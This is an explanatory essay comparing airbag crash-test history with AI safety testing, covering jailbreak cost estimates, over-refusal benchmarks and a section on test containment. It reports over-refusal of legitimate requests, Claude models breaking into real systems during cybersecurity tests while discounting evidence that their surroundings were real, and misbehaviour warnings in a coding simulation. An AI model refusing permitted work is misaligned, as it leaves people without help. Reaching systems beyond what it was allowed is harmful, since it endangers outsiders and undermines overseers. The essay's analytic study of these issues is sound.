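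For misuse, testers therefore have to base the severity level on the attacker's skill, time and money, and report the best attack found within those limits. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) applies this idea to four leading models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as hacking or chemical weapons. The estimates ranged from less than $100 for one model to more than $14,000 for another.

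These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many such jailbreaks. An attacker can also choose the least protected model, so one developer's strong safeguards may do little to reduce overall misuse if a comparable model is easy to break. Car buyers, by contrast, benefit from a safer car even if other manufacturers sell dangerous ones.

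The right budget also depends on the harm. A $14,000 cost would be a small obstacle to a well-funded group seeking help with a biological weapon. Frequency still matters, because many more people can afford a $50 attack than a $50,000 one. But the relevant number is how many people have the motive and the means, and past requests are a poor guide to it because people who know that a model will refuse may never ask.

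### New abilities with no accident record

Past conversations also reveal little about abilities that earlier models lacked. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could take over the AI Security Institute's hardened network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never managed. Few users would have had reason to ask the older model for such an attack, so replaying its conversations with the newer one would hardly test the ability. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the method works when models' abilities jump suddenly.

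Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a deployment simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about the kind of work OpenAI's staff already gave its models, but much weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with the new model's hacking skills.

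Crash records in 1970 were poor, but thousands of people had already died in frontal crashes. For a new AI ability, the harmful events may not have happened yet. Testers then have to set the first severity level from capability tests and a judgment about who might use the ability, and treat the lack of recorded harm as unknown risk, not zero risk. After release, they can look for warning signs before the first failure. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which would show how close users are to getting a dangerous reply and roughly how many more queries it might take.

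## When a harder test makes the product more dangerous

Crash records and usage logs can show which conditions to test, but not what manufacturers will change to pass the test. A change that protects one person may endanger another. In the 1990s, American air bags that had passed a demanding crash test killed children and small women in crashes they would otherwise have survived.

### An air bag for an average man

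In 1993 NHTSA began to require air bags in new cars and light trucks. These vehicles had to pass Standard 208's 30 mph wall crash using a dummy the size of an average man, with and without a seat belt. The unbelted test was harder, so engineers usually designed the bag for it and then ran the belted test as a check. NHTSA had good reason to test without belts, because more than two-thirds of the people who died in frontal crashes weren't wearing one.

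An unbelted person keeps moving at the car's original speed while the car stops. The airbag has to absorb the person's kinetic energy by pushing back over a distance, and the energy it absorbs equals the force times that distance. The table uses the weights of NHTSA's dummies and ignores the energy that the knee padding and steering column absorb.

| Unbelted occupant | Energy at 25 mph | Energy at 30 mph |
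|---|---|---|
| Average man, 78 kg | 4,900 joules | 7,000 joules |
| Small woman, 50 kg | 3,100 joules | 4,500 joules |

A 30 mph crash has 44% more energy than a 25 mph crash ((30/25)² = 1.44), so the airbag has to push 44% harder, push over a 44% longer distance, or do some of both. A deeper bag reaches further towards a person sitting close to the wheel, and a more forceful one may hit that person harder.

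The bag also has to be in place before the person reaches it, so it inflates quickly, typically at 200 mph according to the regional newspaper Valley News. The force is greatest at the start, when the bag bursts through its cover. Someone sitting at a normal distance meets the bag once it is full, but someone leaning against the cover takes the initial blow to the head, neck or chest. Rear-facing infant seats put a baby's head in that position. Older children were usually that close because they weren't wearing a belt and slid forward when the driver braked. Most of the deaths happened in fairly slow crashes.

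In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, the appeals court ruling that eventually settled the dispute, Judge Tatel (2004) reports the air bag deaths that alarmed the public. By February 1997, NHTSA had documented 38 crashes in which an air bag killed a child. Air bags had also killed 21 drivers and two adult passengers. By April 2000, the confirmed total had reached 158 deaths, including those of 92 children.

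NHTSA estimated that air bags saved 5,303 people over roughly the same period, or about 34 for every confirmed air bag death. But 85% of those saved were drivers, while most of those killed were children. NHTSA said in 1997 that a safety device should not kill a significant number of people in crashes that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them.

None of the required tests put a child or a small woman near the airbag, so a car could pass them all with a bag that would kill a six-year-old.

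### The sled test

In March 1997 NHTSA gave manufacturers an easier way to certify their cars. Instead of crashing a car with unbelted dummies inside, they could put it on a sled, accelerate it rapidly backwards so that the dummies lurched forwards, and fire the air bags at a preset moment. The sled test was nominally 30 mph, but NHTSA considered it roughly equivalent to hitting a wall at 22 mph. Since the car never hit anything, the test couldn't show how well its front end absorbed a crash or whether its sensors would fire the air bags in time. NHTSA planned to end the option in September 2001.

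Manufacturers responded quickly. On average, pressure rose about 22% more slowly in the driver's bag in 1998 models than in 1997 models, and about 14% more slowly in the passenger's bag. Some companies also moved the bag deeper into the steering wheel or changed the way it unfolded. In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 air bag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models.

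The new bags were only part of the reason for this 66% fall. Parents had also heard the warnings. In cars with passenger air bags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999, according to NHTSA's records of fatal crashes.

### 25 or 30 mph

In June 1998, Congress passed a law that required NHTSA to improve protection for people of different sizes, with and without belts, while minimising the danger from air bags to infants, children and others. The law didn't specify a test speed, and NHTSA changed its mind about the speed several times.

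| Date | Test with unbelted dummies |
|---|---|
| Before March 1997 | Wall crash at up to 30 mph |
| March 1997 | Sled test allowed instead, equivalent to about 22 mph |
| September 1998 (proposal) | Wall crash at up to 30 mph, with a small-woman dummy added |
| November 1999 (proposal) | Wall crash with a maximum between 25 and 30 mph, or an offset crash with a maximum between 30 and 35 mph |
| March 2000 (unpublished draft) | Wall crash at up to 25 mph, rising to 30 mph from September 2007 |
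| May 2000 (rule) | Wall crash at up to 25 mph, as an interim speed |

The carmakers first defended the sled test and later agreed to a wall crash at 25 mph. IIHS and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sided with them. In February 2000 the two organisations and three other safety groups warned the government that a 30 mph test would return some air bags to the power levels that had killed people, with no added benefit in faster crashes. Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumers Union wanted the 30 mph test.

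Supporters of a 30 mph test could point to NHTSA's own estimate that, if manufacturers did only the minimum needed to pass at 25 mph, 248 to 413 more people could die each year than with a 30 mph test. About half of all deaths in frontal crashes happened at a delta-V above 30 mph, and the Center for Auto Safety added that almost 20% happened between 25 and 30. Public Citizen recalled that General Motors had said in the 1980s that it could pass a 25 mph test with softer interiors and no air bag. Injury limits were looser then, so this doesn't show that a car could have met the 2000 rule without an air bag, but it suggests how little a 25 mph test once required.

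On the other side, NHTSA worried about how companies would use air bags with two levels of inflation, which were just coming onto the market. The obvious design would use the gentle level for small people and the strong level for large ones. But to protect a small woman sitting close to the wheel at 30 mph, the gentle level would have to inflate faster, which would make it more dangerous to a child against the dashboard in a slow crash. The agency said it wanted companies to get the new bags right the first time, because another series of deaths could turn the public against air bags.

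IIHS argued that more powerful air bags wouldn't save anyone. It knew of no otherwise survivable frontal crash in which someone had died because the bag was too weak. In its studies, drivers with air bags died because the car collapsed around them, because they were thrown out, or because of the bag itself, which was the most likely cause in about 15% of the frontal deaths. This is good evidence against making bags more powerful, but much weaker evidence that less powerful bags would be safe, since the bags in those crashes came mostly from cars that had to pass the test at 30 mph.

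NHTSA therefore had to predict whether companies would weaken their airbags if the rule allowed it. It thought they wouldn't, because they hadn't weakened them as far as the sled test allowed, weaker airbags would save hardly any money, and companies needed good results in the 35 mph rating test with belted dummies. The industry had also promised in writing not to reduce protection in high-speed crashes. Public Citizen replied that nobody could enforce the promise.

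The rule also set a minimum speed, which drew less attention. Earlier versions of the unbelted test applied at any speed up to the maximum. A company that has to protect an unbelted dummy at low speeds may set the bag to fire in slow crashes, where it is most likely to do more harm than good. NHTSA therefore started the unbelted test at 20 mph. Separate tests check that the bag's gentle setting, used in crashes up to 16 mph, won't seriously injure someone leaning against it. The 4 mph gap gives the car's sensors some room for error when they choose between the gentle setting and the stronger one. Delphi, which made air bag systems, objected that an unbelted person without an air bag could suffer a serious neck injury at as little as 10 to 14 mph.

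### Whether the speed was to blame

The carmakers' case depended on the claim that passing at 30 mph required dangerous airbags. NHTSA's engineers had tested this by crashing 1998 and 1999 models at 30 mph with unbelted dummies, and published the results in *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000).

| Dummy | Passed on the driver's side | Passed on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
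| Average man | 12 of 14 vehicles | 13 of 14 vehicles |
| Small woman | 5 of 7 vehicles | 4 of 7 vehicles |

Companies had already made many of these air bags less powerful, yet nearly all the vehicles protected the average man at 30 mph. But only three of the seven vehicles protected the small woman in both seats.

The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers used the Toyota Tacoma pickup to illustrate the conflict between the two dummies. In the passenger seat, the small woman dummy's neck reading was more than twice the limit, and the Alliance blamed the size and power that the bag needed to protect the man. NHTSA disagreed because the man's chest reading was only 36 g, against a limit of 60 g, so the bag had more power than it needed to protect him. The truck also failed the neck test at 25 mph with both dummies. The engineers concluded that the bag probably had a design fault, because it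 stopped the head while the chest kept moving.

The Saturn SL1, a small car, was the consumer groups' best evidence. It passed at 30 mph with both dummies by a margin of at least 20%, and it also passed the test with the small female dummy leaning against the steering wheel. Its driver's airbag held about 42 litres, compared with an average of 54, so it didn't rely on a large bag to pass.

One good car shows that a design is possible, but not how quickly every company could copy it. The Saturn's success in protecting drivers from the steering wheel also isn't evidence about children in the passenger seat, who were much harder to protect from an airbag with a single level of inflation. For them, the most promising solution was a weight sensor that switched the airbag off.

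Still, these results make it hard to blame the 30 mph speed alone. The old test's bigger flaw was probably that it covered only an average man sitting well back from the bag. Engineers could protect him with a forceful airbag, and no required test measured what that force did to anyone else. NHTSA agreed that a 30 mph test wouldn't require a general return to more powerful bags. It chose 25 mph because companies now had to pass many new tests at once, and it couldn't predict how soon the technology would let them do so at 30 mph.

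### The lawsuit

The consumer groups proposed a compromise that would require cars to pass at 30 mph but let SUVs and light trucks pass at 25 mph, because their stiffer frames stop more abruptly. NHTSA rejected it in December 2001, saying that stiff frames had been only one of its six reasons and that many small cars also stop abruptly. It also argued that engineers design a car's air bags around the most severe test, so making that test harder leaves them less freedom to improve protection in other kinds of crashes, such as crashes into poles.

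Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety sued, and IIHS filed a brief supporting NHTSA. The two sides disagreed about what "improve" meant in the 1998 law. The consumer groups wanted to compare the new rule with the air bags already on sale, most of which could pass at 30 mph with the average-man dummy. NHTSA compared it with the sled test. In July 2004 the judges accepted NHTSA's comparison because the law expressly allowed the agency to keep the sled test. A real crash at 25 mph was plainly harder than a simulated one equivalent to 22 mph.

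NHTSA estimated that bags designed to just pass the new test could save at least 64 to 144 more people than bags designed to just pass the sled test. *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, by Public Citizen's lawyers Tankersley and Vladeck (2003), called this a comparison with a hypothetical world, since real bags were already better than either test required. That objection was right, but it also applies to the 248 to 413 deaths on Public Citizen's side of the argument, because both estimates assume that companies build the worst bag the rule allows.

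The consumer groups also claimed that the choice of 25 mph was arbitrary. Courts give agencies a lot of leeway on such choices, so the judges asked only whether NHTSA had considered the evidence and explained its choice rationally. They found its prediction about manufacturers reasonable and thought it sensible to collect data before setting a permanent speed. Tatel wrote of the 30 mph test, "Perhaps the record could have supported such a standard." The ruling therefore established that NHTSA was allowed to choose 25 mph, not that 25 mph was safer.

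Claybrook and Ditlow (2004), who led the two groups, said in a statement that day, *Court Ruling in Air Bag Case Misguided; Public Remains at Risk*, that by NHTSA's own estimates the rule would lead to 400 more deaths a year. They left out that the estimate assumed manufacturers would do only the minimum. They also complained that NHTSA had taken no public steps towards a permanent test speed, although the interim one applied only up to 2006. The test speed is still 25 mph.

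### What happened to the deaths

Deaths caused by air bags almost disappeared. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) reports two confirmed deaths in 2007 and one in 2008. The agency then stopped publishing regular counts. According to Valley News, NHTSA estimated that air bags caused more than 290 deaths from 1990 to 2008, most of them in vehicles made before 1998.

Gentler airbags, moving children to the back seat, weight sensors and the new tests with child dummies all probably helped lower the death rate. The 25 mph speed can't explain most of the fall, because the rate had already dropped by two-thirds in 1998 models and companies only began to phase in the new rule in September 2003.

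Some studies have also examined whether adults lost protection. An IIHS study compared 1998 and 1999 models, whose airbags were certified by the sled test, with the 1997 versions. *Estimated risk driver death generally lower when airbags inflate less force*, a summary from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that people in the newer cars, SUVs and minivans, but not pickups, were less likely to die in a serious crash. Other analyses found no overall loss of protection for adults, although they couldn't rule out a somewhat higher risk for some unbelted drivers.

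This supports NHTSA's prediction that companies would do more than the bare minimum. The sled test was even easier than the 25 mph crash, and it didn't lead to hundreds of additional deaths. But most of those bags could still have passed at 30 mph, so the studies can't show what would have happened if companies had weakened them as far as the test allowed. They also can't show whether a 30 mph test would have produced even better bags.

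### When a harder test mainly costs money

A test can also be too severe without endangering anyone. In 1982 NHTSA lowered the impact speed that bumpers had to withstand from 5 mph to 2.5 mph, which cut the impact energy by three-quarters. The bumper standard existed to save consumers money, and the agency calculated that lighter bumpers would save them more on the car and its fuel than they would add in repair costs. The same appeals court that later heard the air bag case upheld the change in *Center for Auto Safety v. Peck* (1985).

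NHTSA needed different evidence for the two disputes. It could add up repair bills, fuel and purchase prices in dollars for bumpers, but for air bags it had to weigh the protection of unbelted adults in fast crashes against the danger to children in slow ones.

### Models that refuse too much

AI developers face a choice like the one over air bags when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. If a safety test contains only dangerous requests, a model can improve its score by refusing more of everything, and would get 100% by refusing every request. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model turns away people with a legitimate reason to ask, such as a nurse who needs to know what dose of a painkiller is fatal, or a network administrator who needs to understand an attack to stop it.

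*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models refuse safe requests. It uses 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill", or stop, a Python process. It also includes 200 similar requests that are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, running with Meta's original safety instructions, refused 38% of the safe requests outright. A test with only the unsafe requests would have missed these refusals.

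*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models on a much larger set. The models that refused the most toxic requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Safety training is the most likely cause of the extra refusals, though a correlation between models doesn't prove it. The harmless requests looked dangerous, so the results don't show how often the models refused ordinary users. The models are also old, and newer ones may well handle the trade-off better.

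A small increase in how often a model refuses legitimate questions can affect many people, because these questions are usually far more common than malicious ones. Suppose a model gets a million questions about dangerous drug doses, and one in a thousand comes from someone who wants to poison somebody. Further training raises the refusal rate from 90% to 99% for would-be poisoners, but also from 1% to 5% for everyone else. The model then refuses 90 more malicious questions and about 40,000 more legitimate ones.

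| | Questions | Refused before | Refused after | Additional refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 90 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 9,990 | 49,950 | 39,960 |

The model now refuses 444 more legitimate users for each additional poisoner it refuses. That would be a bad trade if the answer is printed on the pill packet, because the poisoner can read it there, while a parent whose child has swallowed some pills may lose valuable time. It could be a good trade if the answer would help someone make a weapon that kills thousands. Judging the trade requires the table's refusal rates for both dangerous and legitimate requests.

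Developers can get the other half from paired tests, which put each dangerous request next to a legitimate one that resembles it and score the model's replies to both. This makes developers improve protection and limit the side effects together, roughly as the 1998 law did for air bags. Graders also have to read the replies, because a model can avoid a formal refusal and still give the nurse an answer too vague to use.

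Changing how the model responds can ease the conflict, much as the air bag with two levels of inflation did. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers rewarded a model for being as helpful as it could within safety limits, instead of training it to decide whether to answer or refuse. A model trained this way might explain in general terms how a type of attack works but leave out the usable code. The researchers reported that these models were safer and more helpful, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and that their remaining failures were less serious.

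The 30 mph crash test didn't force Saturn to build a dangerous air bag, and more severe jailbreak tests likewise don't have to produce a model that refuses too much. The danger comes from raising the severity of one test without measuring the side effects, which are harder to measure for AI. NHTSA could investigate and count each air bag death, but someone who gets an unhelpful answer usually closes the window without reporting it.

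### When the test itself does the damage

A crash laboratory controls everything the car can hit, but AI tests are not always so well contained. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, testers give it hacking tools, switch off its safeguards and make the target as realistic as they can. These conditions make the test informative, but they also make the model dangerous to outsiders if it can reach systems beyond the test environment.

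In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

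Telling a model that nothing is real removes one of its reasons to hold back, so the testers' own barriers must be reliable. They can check that the test network has no route to the outside before the model starts, watch its traffic during the run, and cut the connection if it contacts an unknown address. They can also leave out the internet, as the AI Security Institute did on its Zero Energy network. That makes the test less like a real attack, in which a hacker could look things up online. Testers can restore some realism by giving the model saved copies of the websites it is likely to need.

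## Whom crash test dummies represent

In the 1990s, air bags killed children and small women in cars that had passed a crash test with only one size of dummy, an average man. The choice of dummy affects how hard a test is to pass because a crash that one body survives may badly injure another. The choice of simulated user has a similar effect in an AI stress test. While preparing its 2006 rule, NHTSA crashed 18 vehicles into a wall at 35 mph with belted dummies the size of a small woman. In six of these crashes, a head, chest or neck reading exceeded the legal limit. In comparable crashes with the average-man dummy, every reading stayed within the limits.

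### How a dummy stands in for a person

Engineers begin a dummy's design with a height and a weight, which they usually describe by percentile. The dummy for the average man is at the 50th percentile for men, and the one for a small woman is at the 5th percentile for women, so about 95% of women are larger.

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023), an audit of NHTSA's dummies for Congress, describes how researchers make a dummy respond like a human body. They put human cadavers through controlled impacts, measure the forces and movements, and look for injuries such as broken ribs. Then they repeat the impacts with the dummy. If its chest compresses and its head moves much as the cadavers' did, engineers call it biofidelic. Researchers also use the paired tests to produce an injury risk curve, by matching each dummy reading with the injuries that the same impact caused in a cadaver.

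A dummy also has to give similar readings when testers repeat a crash, whether they use the same dummy or another of the same model. Otherwise a poor score may reflect the dummy rather than the car. In *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report that the arm of WorldSID, the dummy Euro NCAP uses in side crashes, sometimes presses on its top rib. A minor change in the arm's position can increase the compression of that rib from about 20 mm to 40 mm, which raises the estimated risk of a chest injury from 0% to 50%.

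### From an average man to a small woman

The standard dummy for frontal crashes, the Hybrid III, dates from 1978 and represents a man who is 175 cm tall and weighs 78 kg. It has been in NHTSA's rules since 1986. The 2000 air bag rule added a dummy representing a 50 kg woman to Standard 208's crash tests. It also included tests with infant and child dummies to check that air bags would not harm children sitting too close. In 2009 NHTSA began requiring a dummy representing a small woman in the driver's seat for a test in which the car hits a pole sideways.

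The small female dummy is largely a scaled-down version of the male dummy. Scaling keeps the proportions the same and multiplies every length by the same factor, *k*, so weight is multiplied by *k*³. The female dummy weighs 64% as much as the male (50/78), which makes *k* the cube root of 0.64, or 0.86. Multiplying the male dummy's height by 0.86 gives 151 cm, close to the female dummy's actual height of about 150 cm.

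Researchers also scaled most of the female dummy's injury criteria from the male dummy's. Standard 208 allows the male dummy's chest to compress by 63 mm and the female dummy's by 52 mm, or 83% as much. Euro NCAP used nearly the same ratio to derive the female dummy's 18 mm limit for full marks from the male dummy's 22 mm limit.

The main reason for scaling was probably a lack of data. Most cadaver research had used bodies close in size to the average man, and such experiments are expensive. Scaling gave NHTSA a small dummy without decades of new tests. Testers could also reasonably expect a car that protects both a small woman and an average man to protect most people in between.

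But scaling assumes that women differ from men only in size. GAO notes that women tend to have less muscle, a lower centre of gravity and wider hips, which can change how a seat belt fits. Kahane found in 2013 that women also have weaker bones and smaller necks relative to their heads. If a woman's ribs break at a smaller compression than scaling predicts, the 52 mm limit is too lenient.

The problem is worse for children, because researchers generally regard experiments on child cadavers as taboo. Ellway and colleagues warn against relying on chest limits scaled down from adults. Those limits mostly predict broken ribs, and children's ribs are so flexible that they rarely break.

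### Which dummy sits where

NHTSA uses two adult sizes in its frontal and side tests.

| Test | Driver | Other dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal frontal wall crash | Average man or small woman | Same size, front passenger seat |
| Legal frontal offset crash | Small woman | Small woman, front passenger seat |
| Legal side crash with a moving barrier | Average man | Small woman, rear seat |
| Legal side crash into a pole | Average man or small woman | None |
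| Rating: frontal wall crash | Average man | Small woman, front passenger seat |
| Rating: side crash with a moving barrier | Average man | Small woman, rear seat |
| Rating: side crash into a pole | Small woman | None |

NHTSA officials told GAO that they considered the male dummy in the driver's seat of the frontal rating test representative of the average adult of either sex, and the female dummy beside it representative of smaller adults and older children. Using both dummies covered both sizes without the cost of a second crash. But most licensed American drivers are now women, and a car can earn five stars in this test without being tested for how well it protects a small woman in the driver's seat. The legally required test measures this protection but doesn't grade it.

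Seat position matters too. NHTSA moves the seat all the way forward for the small female dummy and to the middle of its track for the male dummy, although most people of any size sit in neither position. IIHS asked the agency in 2002 to place dummies where drivers actually sit. NHTSA refused in 2004 because it saw no compelling evidence that the change would improve safety.

NHTSA puts no dummies in the back seat in any of its frontal tests, and it uses its child dummies mostly to test child seats on a sled. Several people GAO interviewed said that back-seat protection had fallen behind as a result. Euro NCAP puts dummies the size of a six-year-old and a ten-year-old in the back seat for its 50 km/h frontal crash test.

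In 2026 Euro NCAP also began to vary its adult dummies more. In a new 35 km/h frontal crash, a dummy representing a small woman sits in the driver's seat, with an average-man dummy beside it and another small-woman dummy behind. A dummy representing a 95th-percentile man is used in two sled tests. In one, it is in the driver's seat in a simulated 56 km/h crash, the most demanding combination of weight and speed.

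### How much greater women's risk is

Researchers who compare men and women in similar crashes usually find that women are at greater risk, but the estimates vary widely.

| Published | Crashes or cars studied | Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Crashes from 1975 to 2010 | Death | 17% higher risk |
| 2019 | Frontal crashes from 1998 to 2015 | Serious injury | 73% higher odds |
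| 2022 | Cars from model years 1960 to 2009 | Death | 18.3% higher risk |
| 2022 | Cars from model years 2010 to 2020 | Death | 6.3% higher risk |
| 2022 | Cars from model years 2015 to 2020 | Death | 2.9% higher risk |
| 2026 | Frontal crashes, 2000–2015 and 2017–2022 | Moderate or worse injury | 46% higher odds |

The 2019 estimate comes from Jason Forman and colleagues, who studied people wearing seat belts. News reports often omit that the estimate is for serious injuries. For example, *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women* (McMurray and McAvoy, 2025) reports that women are 73% more likely to be injured in a head-on crash. The other studies are NHTSA's own.

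Kahane's 17% figure mostly describes old cars. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) points out that many of them predate modern belts and air bags. The fall from 18.3% to 6.3% in newer models is statistically significant. The 2.9% estimate for the newest cars is much less certain. Its margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so women's risk of death in those cars could be anywhere from 7% lower than men's to 13% higher.

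For the 2026 injury study, NHTSA's researchers built 150 statistical models for different injuries and types of crash, accounting for factors such as seat belts and seating position. NHTSA reports that women had a significantly higher risk than men in 26% of the models, or 39. If the sexes did not differ, about four of the 150 models would show a significantly higher risk for women by chance. The comparison is rough because the models overlap, but 39 is too many for chance to be a good explanation.

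The largest differences between women and men were in moderate injuries. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 62% higher for the leg, from hip to foot, and 128% higher for the foot and ankle. These injuries are rarely fatal, but they can make walking difficult for years.

The researchers found no significant difference between the sexes for most serious injuries, including those to the head, neck, chest and abdomen, and few significant differences in side and rear crashes. The risks could still differ, because serious injuries are rare and a sample of crashes can easily miss a real difference. But these results make 73% look too high as a general estimate for current cars. The 2019 study included no crashes after 2015.

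Even if the gap in the risk of death between men and women is now small, a regulator has to decide which group to prioritize. An agency that wants to prevent the most deaths might start with men, who still account for most deaths in crashes. One that wants every occupant to have the same chance in the same crash would start with women. NHTSA gave men's larger share of deaths as its reason for developing an advanced male dummy before a female one, and safety groups objected to that order.

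### Old age and body weight

Age affects the risk of injury or death far more than sex does. Kahane estimated that a 75-year-old driver is about five times as likely to die as a 21-year-old in a similar crash. In the 2026 study, every age group over 24 had a higher risk of injury than the youngest group in all types of crash except rollovers. The difference between the sexes also changes with age. Kahane found that among drivers aged 65 to 96, women were less likely to die than men.

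NHTSA has no dummy that represents an old person. It suggested a "silver car" rating for older buyers in 2013 but never introduced one. Its frontal rating test runs at 35 mph. Older people are often hurt in slower crashes, where restraints tuned for 35 mph may be too stiff for them.

Euro NCAP represents older people by changing the chest compression limit for its small female dummy, rather than by building a new dummy. In the 35 km/h crash, a car gets no points for this dummy's chest if compression reaches 34 mm, the level at which a 65-year-old would have a 50% risk of serious injury. In the 56 km/h sled test, which assumes a 45-year-old, the limit is 42 mm. Standard 208 allows 52 mm. A 35 km/h crash has about 40% of the energy of a 56 km/h one, but the stricter limit can make it a demanding test.

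Body weight is harder to represent. Researchers usually measure it with the body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. About 42% of American adults have a BMI of 30 or more, the threshold for obesity. In NHTSA's 2026 study, these people often had a significantly higher risk of injury, especially in frontal crashes.

The reasons are less clear. A belt may fit badly over a large abdomen and take longer to restrain the body. But in some crashes the extra tissue may protect people. One researcher told GAO that the effect depends on where a person carries the weight.

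The existing large dummy doesn't represent obese occupants. It models a 95th-percentile man who is 188 cm tall and weighs 101 kg, and his body mass index of 28.6 is below the threshold for obesity. The dummy is also a scaled-up version of the average male dummy, without the additional abdominal fat that changes how a seat belt fits. Carmakers use it in development, but NHTSA doesn't use it in any of its crash tests.

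### Whether better dummies would close the gap

Some of the difference in injury risk between men and women comes from the cars they drive and the kinds of crashes they are in, which a new dummy can do little to change. Brumbelow and Jermakian of IIHS studied crashes from 1998 to 2015 and found that women tend to drive smaller and lighter cars. In side and rear crashes, women were also more likely to be in the vehicle that was hit than in the one that hit it. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, women's additional risk was smaller for some injuries, though a difference in moderate lower-leg injuries remained.

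IIHS researchers are also "content and confident" that the current dummies do a good job, its spokesman Joe Young told McMurray and McAvoy, and he said safety has improved dramatically with them. The gap in deaths shrank while testers were using a scaled-down female dummy, which supports his view. GAO also cites a study of Florida crashes in which women's risk of severe injury fell after NHTSA introduced that dummy. But the rule that introduced it also changed air bags in many other ways, so the study can't isolate the dummy's effect.

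The case for a better dummy is strongest for the lower leg, where women's additional risk is clearest. The dummies in NHTSA's tests have no sensors there, so the star ratings don't account for broken ankles. The agency proposed leg sensors in 2002, then dropped the idea in favour of a new generation of dummies. Adding sensors to the existing dummies might have provided some of the same information much sooner, though it would not have corrected their proportions.

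### A small woman or an average one

Critics of both the old and the new female dummy point out that a 5th-percentile woman is very small. The average American woman weighs 73 kg, much closer to the male dummy's 78 kg than to the small woman's 50 kg. GAO suggests that the male dummy may represent the average woman's weight fairly well. But it is much taller than she is, and height also affects where someone's knees and head are in a crash.

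NHTSA's reason for using a small female dummy is that small people were in more danger. Air bags had killed some of them, and people no taller than 163 cm (5 ft 4 in) suffered a disproportionate share of the serious and fatal injuries in side crashes. The small female dummy was closer in size to this group than the average male dummy was. However, 163 cm is roughly the average height of an American woman, so the group includes about half of all women. The injury pattern is therefore a good reason to test with a dummy smaller than the average man, but a weaker reason to choose one only 150 cm tall.

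The 2026 injury study weakens the argument further, because height had no significant effect on 86% of the injuries examined. But many of the cars in that study were designed for tests with the small female dummy, which may be why short people did no worse in them.

The most direct evidence for using an average-woman dummy comes from rear crashes, which often cause whiplash, an injury to the soft tissue of the neck. *Initial Studies of Dynamic Responses of Female and Male Volunteers* cites statistics since the mid-1960s in which women were up to three times as likely as men to get whiplash in similar crashes. Testers still assess seats with an average-man dummy.

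Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) simulated rear crashes at 16 km/h using dummies of an average man and an average woman in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. In real crashes, these seats had protected one sex significantly better than the other. The two dummies moved in noticeably different ways, so the male dummy's results were a poor guide to the female dummy's.

In *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) suggest why the Saab's head restraint, which is meant to reduce whiplash, reduced men's risk more than women's in real crashes. In six sled tests, the restraint seems to have pushed the average female dummy's head forward. A measure of neck strain in that direction was almost twice as high for the female dummy as for the male one.

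However, both dummies were well below the recommended limit on the usual neck criterion. Adding an average-woman dummy to the standard test would not have exposed the problem unless testers had also measured the forward movement. The seats date from 1998 to 2002, so the tests can't show how common the problem is in current cars. The tests also didn't include a small-woman dummy, so although they are good evidence against testing only with male dummies, they don't show that testing with a small-woman dummy and an average-man dummy is inadequate.

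### The THOR-05F

NHTSA plans to replace the dummy that represents a small woman in frontal tests with the THOR-05F, whose shape and responses are based on female bodies. The new dummy has more than 150 sensors, including some in the lower legs, and collects about three times as many injury measurements as the current one. The government published its design on November 20, 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) explains that manufacturers can now build the dummy and try it in their cars. NHTSA will consider it for ratings and legal tests only after issuing a final rule.

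The agency has been late before. In 2013 it expected to decide in 2014 on an advanced small-woman dummy for frontal ratings. In a 2023 audit, GAO criticised this and other missed dates and recommended a plan, with milestones, that would also cover older and heavier people. NHTSA agreed with the recommendation and blamed the delays partly on the work needed to show that a dummy is reliable.

The THOR-05F's history partly supports that explanation. An early version did well in the front seats in six vehicle crashes, but 56 km/h sled tests in the rear seat damaged its chest and broke sensors. Engineers changed the materials, part shapes and sensor positions, and the improved dummy was not damaged in the same test. NHTSA then tested three copies in its own laboratory and a single copy at three outside laboratories. It analysed more than 570 tests and found no problems with consistency.

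NHTSA still has to finish the injury criteria. Researchers are running matched tests on female cadavers and the dummy for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and legs. Until they finish, nobody can say which dummy readings should count as a failure. NHTSA also plans to crash the same car models with the old and new dummies to check that the new limits are reasonable.

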